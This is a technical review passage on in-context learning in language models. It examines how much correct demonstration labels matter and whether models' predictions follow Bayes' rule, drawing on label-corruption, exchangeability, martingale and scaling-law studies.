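Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, tested this with 16 classification and 10 multiple-choice datasets. They used six language models, from GPT-2 Large (774 million weights) to GPT-3, each with two methods, which they count as 12 models. The direct method picks the label with the highest probability after the query. The channel method picks the label that makes the query's text most probable. Prompts had 16 demonstrations. To save money and computing, they ran GPT-3 and the second-largest model on only six of the datasets.

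The researchers scored multiple-choice tasks by accuracy and classification tasks by macro-F1, the average of each class's F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms). This average gives rare classes the same weight as common ones. They tested the changes to the inputs, output set and format on nine of the datasets, with fewer models.

| Change to the demonstrations | What the model loses | Effect on the score |
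| --- | --- | --- |
| Random labels from the right set | Pairing | 0 to 5 points lower than with correct labels |
| Random labels, and unrelated news sentences as inputs | Pairing and inputs | Mostly a further 3 to 16 points lower |
| Random English words as labels | Pairing and output set | A further 5 to 16 points lower (direct), 0 to 2 (channel) |
| Inputs alone or labels alone | Format, and one half of each pair | About as bad as no demonstrations, or worse |

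Random labels lower scores by an average of 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. The invented odds give the same ranking for the direct method. Random labels reduce the average factor against news topics from 180 to 60 (a geometric average). Random English words reduce it to 10, because neither concept predicts a label like "wave".

Ordinary supervised learning can't explain this result. A supervised learner that starts from nothing can learn to connect film reviews with the word "Positive" only from the pairs, so random labels would reduce its accuracy to chance. A pretrained language model has already learned that connection from its training text. It only needs to identify which connection to use, and the other three sources still indicate that. In The Gradient's *In-Context Learning, In Context*, a review of the debate, Min argues that demonstrations mainly help a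 model locate abilities it acquired in training.

The channel results are harder to explain, because using random English words as labels hardly hurts the channel method. If the output set helped a model identify the task, those words should hurt both methods. Min and colleagues suggest this is because the direct method has to produce a label, while the channel method only conditions on one. In that case the demonstrated labels matter largely because they show which words can be answers, and less because they reveal the concept. Both explanations predict that changing the output set will hurt the direct method, which cross-lingual studies such as Tanwar and colleagues' use.

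### When correct labels matter

An average loss of 2.6 points can hide large differences between tasks. Yoo, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*, corrupted a growing share of the labels on 17 classification datasets and fitted a straight line to the results:

accuracy = β₀ + β₁ × (percentage of correct labels)

They call the slope β₁ the sensitivity. In their set-up it averaged 0.309, so each percentage point of wrong labels lowered accuracy by about 0.3 points. Random labels in a two-class task are wrong half the time, which implies a loss of about 15 points. The slope ranged from slightly below zero to 0.815. The highest value came from a hate-speech dataset, where replacing all the correct labels with wrong ones lowered the accuracy of GPT-J, a 6-billion-weight model, by as much as 80 points.

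They also measured how much of the benefit of demonstrations depends on the pairing:

(accuracy with correct labels − accuracy with random labels) / (accuracy with correct labels − accuracy with no demonstrations)

If the three accuracies were 80, 70 and 50 per cent, the ratio would be 10/30, so a third of the benefit would come from the pairing. Like the slope, this ratio varied widely between tasks.

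Two of their findings help explain the disagreement with Min and colleagues. Where the slope was below 0.1, the models could barely do the task even with correct labels, so they had little accuracy to lose. The slope was also lower with the channel method and with prompts that described the task in more detail. A Bayesian would expect more detail to have this effect, because a description is also evidence about the concept, so the pairs add less.

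The hate-speech figure needs some caution because that dataset has many more examples of one class than the other. Corrupting the labels therefore also changes how often each label appears, and models are biased towards frequent labels. But the imbalance accounts for only part of the effect. When the researchers balanced the demonstrations on such datasets, the average slope was still 0.308 for GPT-J and 0.189 for GPT-NeoX, a model with 20 billion weights.

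In *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023) measured both accuracy and the probability of the right label. They tested LLaMa and Falcon models on nine tasks, with as many demonstrations as would fit in the prompt. For LLaMa-2-70B, random labels lowered the average log probability of the right label on every task, by 0.51 nats on the film-review task SST-2 and by 0.80 on news topics. A loss of 0.51 nats could lower a probability from 0.90 to 0.54, which would not affect accuracy in a two-class task because the right label would still be the more likely one.

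They give four reasons why Min and colleagues saw so little effect from random labels. That study did not measure probabilities, stopped at 16 demonstrations, included only one model with more than 20 billion weights, and covered some tasks on which the models did little better than guessing. The damage from random labels grows with the number of demonstrations and tends to be greater in larger models.

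The Bayesian account can accommodate this too, if one of the concepts is "the labels have nothing to do with the inputs". With the probabilities from the example (0.9 and 0.1 against 0.5 each), a random label favours that concept over ordinary sentiment by 0.51 nats on average. If the prior odds are 10,000 to 1 for ordinary sentiment, it would typically still lead by about 3 to 1 after 16 random labels, but trail by about 3 to 1 after 20. A Bayesian predictor could thus ignore random labels in a short prompt and imitate them in a long one. But because nobody has measured the prior, the account could explain almost any outcome this way. Random labels are therefore weaker support for it than they seemed in 2022.

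### Swapped labels and meaningless ones

Swapping the labels is a stricter test than randomising them, because the swapped demonstrations consistently support a different answer. Wei, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, swapped the labels on six two-class tasks with 16 demonstrations per class. They scored answers against the original labels, so a model that follows the demonstrations should score below 50 per cent.

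The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3 to 22.5 per cent. Reversing every answer would have given 9.7, so the model followed the swap in most cases. Google's PaLM models got as low as 31 per cent. The original GPT-3 models, including the largest, fell no lower than about chance. Instruction tuning, which is further training on tasks phrased as instructions, made models less likely to follow the swap. Flan-PaLM, the instruction-tuned version of PaLM, never scored clearly below chance.

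In the example, each swapped demonstration multiplies the odds for the swapped concept by nine, so four demonstrations are enough to overturn prior odds of 1,000 to 1 against it. For the swapped concept to remain less likely after all 32, the prior odds against it would have to exceed 10^30 to 1, which is not credible. But the pairs may be weaker evidence for a small model, because its predictions of which label fits each input are less certain. If each pair multiplies the odds by only 1.5, prior odds of about 430,000 to 1 are enough to outweigh all 32. That could explain why the ability to follow swapped labels increases with model size. Small models may instead lack the swapped concept but have the one in which labels are unrelated to inputs. Their predictions would then be guesses, as the GPT-3 models' were.

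Wei and colleagues also replaced the labels with "foo" and "bar", so the models could not use the meaning of the label words. Small models lost much of their accuracy, while large ones lost little. On RTE, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, PaLM was near chance with 8 and 62 billion weights and well above it with 540 billion. Instruction tuning helped here, unlike with swapped labels, and the smallest Flan-PaLM beat the smallest PaLM by 9.6 per cent. The two results are compatible because "foo" and "bar" have no usual meaning to overcome. Tuning seems to have strengthened the models' use of the pairs, but strengthened their reliance on the usual meanings of label words even more.

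*Beyond the Black Box* (2024) argues that Bayesian updating would produce this kind of adaptation. That accounts for the direction of the change, but Kossen and colleagues found that the change stops too early. With swapped labels, their larger models beat chance at predicting the new labels but stayed less certain than with normal labels, and the gap in certainty levelled off before the prompt was full. Under exact Bayesian updating, the prior's influence should keep shrinking as evidence accumulates. This plateau is a more serious problem for the Bayesian account than any of the random-label results, although longer prompts than these models could read might still have closed the gap.

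### Recognising a task and learning one

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, proposed that the two sides were measuring different abilities, task recognition and task learning. Task recognition uses the inputs and the labels but not how they are paired, so shuffling the labels among the demonstrations would not change the prediction. Task learning uses the pairs to learn a new mapping from inputs to labels.

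One study separated recognizing a task from learning it by testing models on 16 classification datasets in three versions. The first had correct labels, which allow both abilities. The second had random labels, which leave only recognition. The third kept the correct pairings but replaced the labels with numbers, letters or symbols and removed all wording about the task, so the model had to learn the mapping. The replacements changed from one prompt to the next because even "0" turned out to be associated with the negative label.

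With random labels, accuracy barely changed with model size or the number of demonstrations. The smallest GPT-3, with 350 million weights, was about 10 points above chance after eight demonstrations. With abstract labels, accuracy rose steeply as models got larger and as demonstrations were added. At 16 demonstrations, the largest GPT-3 and OPT-66B did as well with abstract labels as with real ones. This resolves much of the dispute, because Min and colleagues mostly tested models with 13 billion weights or fewer, which rely largely on recognition.

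Separating recognition from learning does not decide between the Bayesian account and its rivals. Both could be updates to the same posterior, with recognition driven by the inputs, output set and format, and learning by how inputs are paired with outputs. Pan and colleagues concede that what they call learning may be "an advanced form" of recognition, in which the model matches the new pattern to concepts from pretraining. Mao and colleagues instead distinguish the two by whether the process that generated the data was one the model learned in pretraining. By that definition, following swapped labels would count as recognition if the training text contained enough swapped labels.

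A better test uses a task that pretraining cannot have covered. Kossen and colleagues built one from private messages between two of them, labeling each message with who wrote it. All the LLaMa-2 models beat chance, and larger ones did better. The models may well have had a general concept of telling authors apart, but they could have learned these two writing styles only from the labeled messages in the prompt.

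Frieda Rong's experiment, in which GPT-3 learned to label sports as animals, supports a similar point using familiar words in an odd arrangement. If models compose such a mapping from operations they already know, as the Stanford AI Lab suggests, they still need the pairs to identify the right one. For example, three categories and three labels allow six one-to-one assignments. The inputs, output set and format are the same for all six, so only the pairs distinguish them. One clear demonstration leaves two possible assignments, and a second from another category leaves one. Composition would therefore explain why correct pairs are essential in Rong's task but nearly unnecessary in sentiment classification, where the prior already favours one assignment.

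Recognition and learning seem to be partly separate inside the network. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) traces them to different attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text. Disabling the recognition heads made models give answers outside the set of possible labels, while disabling the learning heads mainly made them choose the wrong label from that set. *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2024) found that the two abilities compete during pretraining, and that models in which they compete more are worse at in-context learning.

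### What newer models do

Most of the models studied in this debate are now several generations old. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 suggest that the pairing of inputs with outputs matters more than Min and colleagues thought, but that the output set still influences a model's answers more than the pairing does.

Gao (2026) shows in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* how models of 3 to 4 billion weights use the demonstration pairs when the labels are arbitrary. Attention heads in the middle layers attach the class of each demonstration's input to the label that follows it. At the query, heads in the upper layers match the query's class to the stored classes and copy the corresponding labels. When the labels are meaningful words, this circuit produces only the part of the answer that depends on the demonstrations, while the part that depends on the words' meanings comes from elsewhere in the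 network. This division resembles the one between a likelihood and a prior, although the circuit looks more like a lookup in memory than a weighing of concepts.

The pairs also have a strong effect on realistic tasks. In *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) had Mistral-7B and Llama-3.3-70B classify political texts, using the labelled texts most similar to each query as demonstrations. Changing only the labels on those texts redirected the predictions. On the two tasks where such demonstrations helped most, taking the most common label among the similar texts, without a language model, achieved 74 to 93 per cent of the improvement. Randomly chosen demonstrations lowered the score in all 12 comparisons. The inputs therefore matter in a way the simple example leaves out, because a labelled text that resembles the query is evidence about the query's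 own label as well as about the task.

Small models still have difficulty with swapped labels. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025), small models gave the swapped label for 51.6 per cent of IMDB film reviews and 52.6 per cent of SST-2 reviews, about the same as guessing. The study also stresses that its "semantic override rate" was exactly zero. That rate is uninformative because it counts answers that match both the true label and its opposite, which is impossible in a two-class task.

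Changing which labels appear in the demonstrations has the largest effects. *In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) tested whether six models with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters could tell descriptions of dogs from descriptions of cats. When all eight demonstrations were labelled "cat", accuracy on dogs was at most 12 per cent, compared with 51 to 86 per cent when the labels were balanced. Qwen3-8B's accuracy on dogs fell from 42 per cent with seven "cat" labels to zero with eight. When Liu instead drew the labels from five nonsense words, such as "foo" and "vex", four models put 42 to 67 per cent of their probability on those five words and less than 0.2 per cent on "dog".

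Liu argues that this contradicts the Bayesian account, because a Bayesian learner should treat assorted nonsense as uninformative. But Liu overlooks that the set of outputs is also evidence. Eight labels that are neither "dog" nor "cat" would be extremely improbable if the task were to answer "dog" or "cat", so the posterior should move to a concept whose answers are nonsense words. Liu accepts the same reasoning for identical labels, which are good evidence for a task whose answer never changes.

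The network's internal processing is harder to reconcile with the Bayesian account. In Llama-3.2-1B, a read-out of the middle layers gave the right animal almost every time, even when all the labels were "cat", but the upper layers then overrode it. The model apparently computed the right answer and then limited its output to words that had appeared as labels. This supports Min and colleagues' explanation of their channel results, that the demonstrated labels limit the vocabulary of answers.

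The same division appears in models that process sound. In *When Demonstrations Fail* (2026), shuffling the labels among audio clips did not make Qwen2.5-Omni and Phi-4-Multimodal less likely to answer in the right format. The study concludes that such models use demonstrations mostly to establish the possible labels and the answer format, rather than to learn how inputs relate to labels.

These are all small or medium-sized open models, and the leading commercial systems may behave differently. If the trends that Wei and Pan and their colleagues found have continued, larger systems should follow the pairs more closely.

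### The prediction for changed prompts

For a task learned in pretraining, changing the set of outputs or the format should hurt performance more than changing which input goes with which label. The prior can make up for missing or noisy pairs because it already links inputs to their usual labels. It can't make up for labels from the wrong set in the same way, since these are evidence for a different concept, a different vocabulary of answers, or both. The prediction should hold less strongly for large models and should fail for tasks like Rong's, where the mapping can be learned only from the pairs.

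A cross-lingual prompt changes the output set but still pairs every English review with its correct English label. The right answer to a Spanish query is a word that appears nowhere in the demonstrations. If the model behaves as Liu's did, nearly all the probability will stay on the English labels, leaving little for "positiva" and "negativa".

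## Do large language models update as Bayes' rule requires?

The statement that language models are Bayesian can mean at least three things:

- The best possible predictor of text from a mixture of concepts is Bayesian.
- A network trained on such text comes close to that predictor.
- A general-purpose model follows Bayes' rule when someone asks it how probable something is.

The statement about the best predictor is a theorem, so no experiment on a language model can refute it. Whether trained networks come close to that predictor is an empirical question, and the one that matters for few-shot prompting, because the answer to a prompt depends on the network's actual probabilities. Stating probabilities on request is a separate skill. A network could average over concepts accurately when predicting the next word and still give a poor answer when asked for a numerical posterior. It could also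 calculate a posterior correctly in writing without doing anything similar when it predicts a label.

### Networks trained on known mixtures

The cleanest evidence about trained networks comes from artificial tasks, where researchers choose the mixture themselves and can compute the ideal prediction. Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal (2023), in *In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism*, trained a 12-layer Transformer on sequences of numerical inputs and outputs. Each sequence came from one of two families of linear functions with ten weights. The first weight was always 3 in one family and −3 in the other, and the remaining nine varied randomly around zero. The ideal prediction is

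prediction = β₁ × (best prediction for family 1) + β₂ × (best prediction for family 2)

where β₁ and β₂ are the posterior probabilities of the two families. This is the posterior predictive again, with families instead of concepts.

The network's errors almost exactly matched those of the formula. Panwar and colleagues also inferred the weights implied by the network's predictions, and these matched the ideal weights at every prompt length. This is better evidence than a match in final accuracy, since the ideal mix of the two families changes with each example. The formula does not require choosing a family before solving the problem, which fits the idea that recognising a task and learning it are updates to a single posterior.

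The network's preferences also came from its training data. When Panwar and colleagues trained it on wave-like functions, it favoured the simpler, low-frequency ones if they dominated the training data, but not if all frequencies were equally common. *Learning Source Structure* (2026) treats the Bayesian interpretation of in-context learning as established by earlier work, but notes departures from the Bayesian rule on function families outside the training data.

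*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) examines such departures. The researchers trained networks on noisy linear regression with eight weights, using prompts with up to 16 examples. Each task was one set of weights, and the researchers varied how many different tasks the training data contained. An ideal predictor for this data would average over only those tasks, so it would do badly on any other.

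With up to about 64 tasks, the networks behaved like this ideal predictor. With more, their predictions moved towards ridge regression, a standard method that fits the examples while keeping the weights small. Ridge regression is the ideal predictor when the weights can take any values and follow a bell curve around zero. The effect of adding training sequences per task reversed between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. Below that range, more sequences brought the network closer to averaging over the training tasks, while above it they brought the network closer to ridge regression.

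A network above the threshold can solve new tasks, but its error on the training tasks is slightly higher than it could be. Raventós and colleagues call this non-Bayesian with respect to the prior in the training data. The "generalizing" predictor, of which ridge regression is a case, is Bayesian with a wider prior, so crossing the threshold changes the network's effective prior.

That is still a problem for the theory of Xie and colleagues, in which the prior is exactly that mix. Larger networks also needed more tasks to reach the threshold, and a stronger penalty on large weights lowered it. So even someone who knew all of a model's training data could not work out its prior from that data alone.

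### Exchangeability and the martingale property

Nobody knows the mixture of concepts in web text, so researchers cannot compute the ideal prediction for a general-purpose language model. But they can give the model simple data and test for properties that any Bayesian predictor of that data must have.

One such property is exchangeability. A sequence of observations is exchangeable if every reordering of it has the same probability:

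p(Z₁, Z₂, …, Zₙ) = p(the same observations in any other order)

Take flips of a coin with an unknown bias, where all biases are equally likely at the start. Bayes' rule then gives

p(next flip is heads) = (1 + heads so far) / (2 + flips so far)

The order of the flips changes the individual factors in a sequence's probability but not their product. The sequence heads, heads, tails has probability 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12, and tails, heads, heads has probability 1/2 × 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/12.

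The martingale property concerns forecasts. Given the same data, the forecast for the next observation must equal the forecast for any later one:

p(Zₙ₊₁ = z | Z₁, …, Zₙ) = p(Zₙ₊ₖ = z | Z₁, …, Zₙ)

After two heads and one tail, the forecast for heads is 3/5. It rises to 4/6 if the next flip is heads and falls to 3/6 if it is tails. Weighted by the probability of each flip, these average 3/5 × 4/6 + 2/5 × 3/6 = 3/5. Imagined flips contain no new information about the coin, so on average they should not move the forecast.

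De Finetti's theorem links exchangeability to Bayesian inference. Under mild conditions, a predictor treats observations as exchangeable if and only if it predicts as though a hidden parameter had a prior and the observations were independent given that parameter. Every exchangeable sequence has the martingale property, so a predictor without it cannot be Bayesian in this sense. However, a predictor can pass the martingale test without being exchangeable.

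### Three experiments on language models

*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) uses the motivating example of a drug company that has results for 50 of the 100 patients in a trial and simulates the rest with a language model. The order of the patients is irrelevant by design. If the model's forecasts drift as it adds simulated patients, its forecast for a patient depends on whether it simulates that patient 51st or 100th.

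Falck and colleagues tested Llama 2, Mistral 7B, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in some experiments, GPT-4. They gave each model a series of observations and had it generate many continuations. They then checked whether the average value stayed constant along the continuations, and whether the statistical link between two simulated values stayed the same however far apart they were. They compared the results with those of a Bayesian reference model.

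| Data | Observed, then simulated | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coin flips, with a 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7 chance of heads | 50, then 25 | Mostly within the reference model's 95 per cent range, except GPT-4 |
| The same coin flips | 50, then 100 | More frequent departures |
| Numbers from a bell curve with mean −1 | 100, then 50 | Clear departures for every model except GPT-3.5 |
| Patients described in words, with a symptom that raises the chance of disease from 0.3 to 0.7 | 80, then 40 | Departures for both models tested, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 |

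Falck and colleagues also measured how quickly the models' uncertainty about a fair coin shrank as the models saw more flips. It shrank at close to the Bayesian rate in the largest GPT-3 and Mistral 7B, but too slowly in Llama 2 and GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 was also overconfident when it had seen few flips. Falck and colleagues conclude that they have falsified the hypothesis that in-context learning is Bayesian.

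The failures on long continuations are the weakest part of this evidence because, as the researchers acknowledge, a small chance of error at each step adds up. If a model has a 1 per cent chance of going off course at each step, it will do so in 22 per cent of continuations of 25 flips and 63 per cent of continuations of 100. The failures on shorter continuations, with numbers and with patients, are harder to explain this way. Madden (2025), in *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents*, takes these failures as a warning to social scientists who use models as simulated survey respondents, and advises against generating new respondents from a prompt that already contains simulated ones. Madden also notes that the instruction-tuned GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generally did worse than older models, so making a model better at conversation may make its forecasts less coherent.

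Still, the conclusion is broader than the tests allow. Any model that generates text one token at a time defines a probability for each sequence, and its predictions follow from those probabilities by conditioning. A failed test means that the model does not treat these observations as independent draws given a hidden parameter. The ideal predictor of Xie and colleagues is Bayesian by construction, but it would fail too, because each state in a hidden Markov model depends on the one before. Order can also be evidence in ordinary text. When people invent coin flips, for example, they tend to avoid long runs, so a model trained on human writing would be right to assign tails a higher probability after several heads in a row.

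The experiments therefore rule out the simplest Bayesian account, in which the model recognises when the order of the data doesn't matter and ignores that order. An account with richer concepts is still possible, but it is much harder to test, as the order effects in Xie and colleagues' GINC dataset showed.

### How models weigh old and new evidence

Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) are more favourable to the Bayesian account in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*. They first asked small open models for a coin flip in 50 different wordings, and every model favoured heads. Stating the coin's bias in the prompt made little difference to models without instruction tuning, which mostly kept the probability of heads at 60 to 80 per cent. Showing them sample flips worked much better. Three flips noticeably improved the predictions, although even 100 did not make them exact.

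To follow the updating step by step, the researchers used 100 flips and changed the chance of heads from 0.75 to 0.25 halfway through. Ordinary Bayesian counting reproduced the general shape of the models' predictions. A better fit came from a rule that multiplies the old counts by a discount factor γ before adding each new flip:

heads count ← γ × heads count + (1 if the flip is heads, otherwise 0)

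The tails count works the same way, and the forecast is the heads count divided by the total. With γ = 1, this is Bayes' rule for a coin that never changes. With a smaller γ, the total weight of past flips cannot exceed 1/(1 − γ), a rough measure of the model's memory.

| Model | γ before instruction tuning | Memory in flips | γ after instruction tuning | Memory in flips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
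| Gemma-2-2B | 0.49 | 2.0 | 0.31 | 1.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.88 | 8.4 | 0.47 | 1.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.69 | 3.2 | 0.91 | 11.2 |

Gupta and colleagues say that the models broadly follow Bayesian updates and that most of the error comes from poor priors. The coin in their experiment changed, and a Bayesian whose prior allowed for changes would discount old flips, as the models did. If the coin had not changed, a Bayesian would have given 100 flips their full weight, not the weight of two or eight, and the claim would overstate how Bayesian the models are. The experiment therefore can't distinguish a defect in the models from a sensible assumption that the coin can change. Gupta and colleagues also say that instruction tuning generally shortens the models' memory, but it lengthened Mistral's.

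Discounting reveals a blind spot in the martingale test. Suppose the current counts are a and b, so that the forecast is f = a/(a + b). The average forecast after one more flip is

(γa + f) / (γ(a + b) + 1) = f

so a model that discounts old evidence passes. It is not exchangeable, however. With γ = 0.5 and both counts starting at 1, heads, heads, tails has probability 0.047, while tails, heads, heads has probability 0.078. The good results on short series of coin flips in the experiments of Falck and colleagues are therefore compatible with heavy discounting. Their check on uncertainty is more likely to detect it, because a discounting model's uncertainty stops shrinking once its memory is full.

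*BayesBench* (2026) found a different kind of error. Models saw 100 coin flips, one per turn of a conversation, and predicted the next flip each time. Their predictions usually moved in the right direction, more clearly in larger models. But smaller models often stayed too close to 50 per cent, while larger ones often moved too close to 0 or 100. The wording of the question may explain part of this overconfidence. If a coin favours heads, the best single guess is always heads, so a model asked for a prediction may be giving its best guess rather than the probability of heads.

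Models may not average over hypotheses at all. In *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences*, Bigelow, Lubana and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3.5 whether sequences of heads and tails were random. As a repeating pattern got longer, the answer switched sharply from "random" to "non-random". They think the model uses only the most probable hypothesis, because averaging would produce a more gradual change. But averaging can also produce a fast change, because each flip that fits a fixed pattern doubles the odds of the pattern over a fair coin. Six or seven flips are enough to raise the pattern's posterior probability from 10 to 90 per cent.

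Whether the model averages over concepts or selects the leading one would matter most in short prompts, where the posterior is still spread out. In the Marie Curie example, "a" has probability 0.38 after one demonstration if the model averages and 0.5 if it selects.

### Putting a price on order effects

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that language models are not exact Bayesian predictors of unordered data. They argue that it is more useful to ask how much worse this makes the models' predictions. They measure this by the extra log loss, which is the log probability that a Bayesian reference gives to what actually comes next minus the log probability that the model gives it. If the data follow the reference's probabilities, the average extra loss per prediction is the KL divergence of the model from the reference.

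When order is irrelevant to the task, this gap splits into two parts:

average gap of a single order = gap of the prediction averaged over orders + cost of order

The part of the gap due to the order of the examples is never negative. Suppose the Bayesian forecast is 0.6, and the model gives 0.7 for one order and 0.5 for the other. The average of the two is 0.6, so its gap is zero. Each order has a gap of about 0.03 bits (a bit is the unit when logarithms are to base 2), all of it due to order.

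After 256 random binary symbols, the gap was 0.020 bits for the Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion weights and 0.011 bits for the one with 14 billion. With four possible symbols, the gaps were 0.039 and 0.022 bits. These are small compared with the one bit carried by a fair coin flip. Averaging over orders reduced the 7-billion-weight model's gap on binary symbols to about 0.002 bits, although Chlon and colleagues measured this divergence in the opposite direction.

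However, few-shot prompts rarely have 256 examples. With four possible symbols, the 7-billion-parameter model's gap after averaging was 0.116 bits with four examples, 0.050 with 16 and 0.005 with 256. The comparison is also least informative for long prompts, because predicting each symbol by its frequency so far then gives almost the same answer as Bayes' rule.

Chlon and colleagues also tested that alternative. After four examples, the model was closer to the Bayesian prediction than to the raw frequencies by 0.76 bits. Raw frequencies are a weak rival, though, because they give a new symbol zero probability, apart from a small minimum that the researchers added to every prediction. When the rival rule first added one to each count, the difference was at most about 0.02 bits and did not always favour the Bayesian reference. Adding one to each count is itself Bayesian, with a uniform prior,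 so the results favour some form of Bayesian smoothing over raw counting but cannot identify the prior.

The order effects come from the way a Transformer encodes position. Chlon and colleagues trained small Transformers without position information, and these were insensitive to order, up to rounding error. In Qwen2.5-7B, restarting the position count at each demonstration reduced the variance between orders about 21-fold. This brought the model closer to exchangeability but made its predictions slightly worse, raising the log loss from 0.616 to 0.636.

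In realistic tasks, order raised the log loss by varying amounts. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, averaging over 16 orders of the demonstrations lowered the log loss only from 0.7235 to 0.7212 and did not reliably change accuracy. On questions with several passages of evidence, averaging over orders lowered it by 0.104 nats per token for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.010 for Llama-3.1-8B.

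Averaging predictions over all orders of the examples preserves the Bayesian account as an approximation but weakens it as an explanation. Any model's predictions stop depending on order once they are averaged this way, so that is not evidence of Bayesian inference. Users also send their examples in one order and get the prediction for that order, not the average.

The averages lie close to the Bayesian values, particularly in long prompts, which supports the account. That may be enough to use the theory as a rough guide to which prompts will work. The claim that a model computes a posterior needs evidence from inside the network, like that of Balcells and colleagues. Chlon and colleagues also provide some. When they transplanted the part of Qwen2.5-7B's activity that encodes the counts from one prompt to another, the predictions largely shifted to match the transplanted counts, while random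 transplants had almost no effect. This shows that the model uses the counts, as a Bayesian would, but a predictor that works from frequencies would use them too.

### Drift when a model answers repeatedly

The martingale test also works on ordinary questions. *From Drift to Coherence* repeatedly asked Llama-3.1-8B the same multiple-choice question, leaving its earlier answers in the prompt. The probabilities of the options shifted during roughly the first five answers and then settled.

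Two methods reduced the drift, and it was lowest when both were used. The first method started the prompt with a few "seed" answers that the model had given independently to the same question. The second fine-tuned the model so that its early predictions matched its later ones.

A stable forecast can still be poor. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, the model's accuracy was 78 per cent when it answered once and 50 per cent when it answered repeatedly without seed answers. With five seed answers, accuracy returned to 78 per cent. The seeds had a less consistent effect on calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy. The average mismatch was 0.107 for a single answer, 0.197 with five seeds, and 0.067 with five seeds and fine-tuning.

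A model that copies the answers already in its prompt would also become stable, so the settling could have a simpler cause than Bayesian inference. The drift was temporary, which makes the findings of Falck and colleagues seem less damaging to the Bayesian account. But the models needed seeds or extra training to show the property, so ordinary pretraining does not automatically produce it.

### Predicting the learning curve

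Another way to test the Bayesian account is to ask whether it predicts how performance improves as demonstrations are added. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, derived a formula for the probability of the right answer after n demonstrations. In its two-concept form, it is

p(right answer after n) = (ρ₁ × P₁^(Kn+1) + ρ₂ × P₂^(Kn+1)) / (ρ₁ × P₁^(Kn) + ρ₂ × P₂^(Kn))

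Here ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the priors of the right concept and its rival, P₁ and P₂ are the probabilities those concepts give to a right answer, and K is how much evidence each demonstration provides. With K = 1, the formula reproduces the probabilities of "Polish" in the Marie Curie example.

Arora and colleagues fitted this law and three alternatives with no Bayesian basis to the learning curves of small Transformers trained on GINC. All four fitted the full data about equally well. When fitted to only the first 5 per cent of each curve and used to predict the rest, the Bayesian law had the lowest error, at 0.049 compared with 0.062 for the best alternative. Its fitted priors were roughly equal, which is correct for GINC, and K generally rose with the length of the demonstrations, as the theory predicts.

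The Bayesian law's advantage mostly disappeared on seven real models with 1 billion to 405 billion weights. Its average error was 0.163, and the other laws' average errors ranged from 0.160 to 0.168. Arora and colleagues therefore say that their results are compatible with a Bayesian interpretation but do not prove it.

The Bayesian law is still attractive in practice because its parameters can be interpreted. For example, in Llama 3.1 8B, instruction tuning appeared to lower the prior probability of harmful answers without preventing the model from relearning them from many harmful examples in the prompt. This interpretation assumes that the law describes what the model does, but a curve without priors fits about as well.

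### Asking a model for its posterior

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, tested the probabilities that general-purpose models give when asked, starting with whether they are coherent, meaning that they follow the basic rules of probability. If a model gives a probability of 0.6 to an event and 0.5 to its opposite, someone could sell it bets on both for a total of 1.10, although only one bet will pay out, returning 1. A set of bets that loses money whatever happens is called a Dutch book, and it exists only if the probabilities break these rules.

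When the researchers asked about related events in separate conversations, Dutch books existed in more than half the cases for nearly every model and rule. When they asked within one conversation, Dutch books were much rarer, existing in 10 per cent of cases for Gemini 2.5 Pro and one case in 30 for Gemma-4-31B. The models apparently stay consistent by using their earlier answers.

The researchers then used two games to test updating. In Twenty Questions, the model had to identify an animal, and they compared its probabilities with those implied by its own judgements of how well each answer fitted each animal. In ProteinWorld, the model had to classify an invented protein from experimental results. The prompt gave the prior and all the distributions needed to calculate the exact posterior.

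Without written reasoning, all five models tested were far from following Bayes' rule in both games. By the end, the probability they assigned to the right answer was over 30 percentage points lower than that of an exact Bayesian player that chose its own questions or experiments. The three models that supported reasoning did much better with it. In the simple version of ProteinWorld, their posteriors were almost exact, and Gemma-4-31B performed as well as the Bayesian player. In Twenty Questions, Gemma stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions.

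A harder version of ProteinWorld had no exact formula for the likelihoods. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised that it needed a simulation, but it couldn't run code, so it made up the results. Once it could run Python, it wrote a working simulation and matched the Bayesian player.

These results bear mainly on whether models can reason by Bayes' rule on request. ProteinWorld is a problem in applied mathematics: the model is given the prior and the means of working out the likelihoods, and must calculate the posterior. In few-shot prompting, nobody states a prior, and the model outputs a label rather than a distribution over concepts. A model that fails at ProteinWorld without reasoning may still do accurate implicit averaging, and one that succeeds with Python need not do any. Twenty Questions comes closer to testing implicit inference because it uses the model's own likelihoods, but it still relies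 on judgements the model makes when asked. Filbry and colleagues similarly distinguish general-purpose models from Transformers trained specifically for Bayesian prediction, which can approximate it.

The improvement from reasoning also does not carry over to the usual classification set-up, where researchers compare the label probabilities before the model writes anything. Any inference has to happen while the model reads the prompt.

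## What can an added instruction do to the inference?

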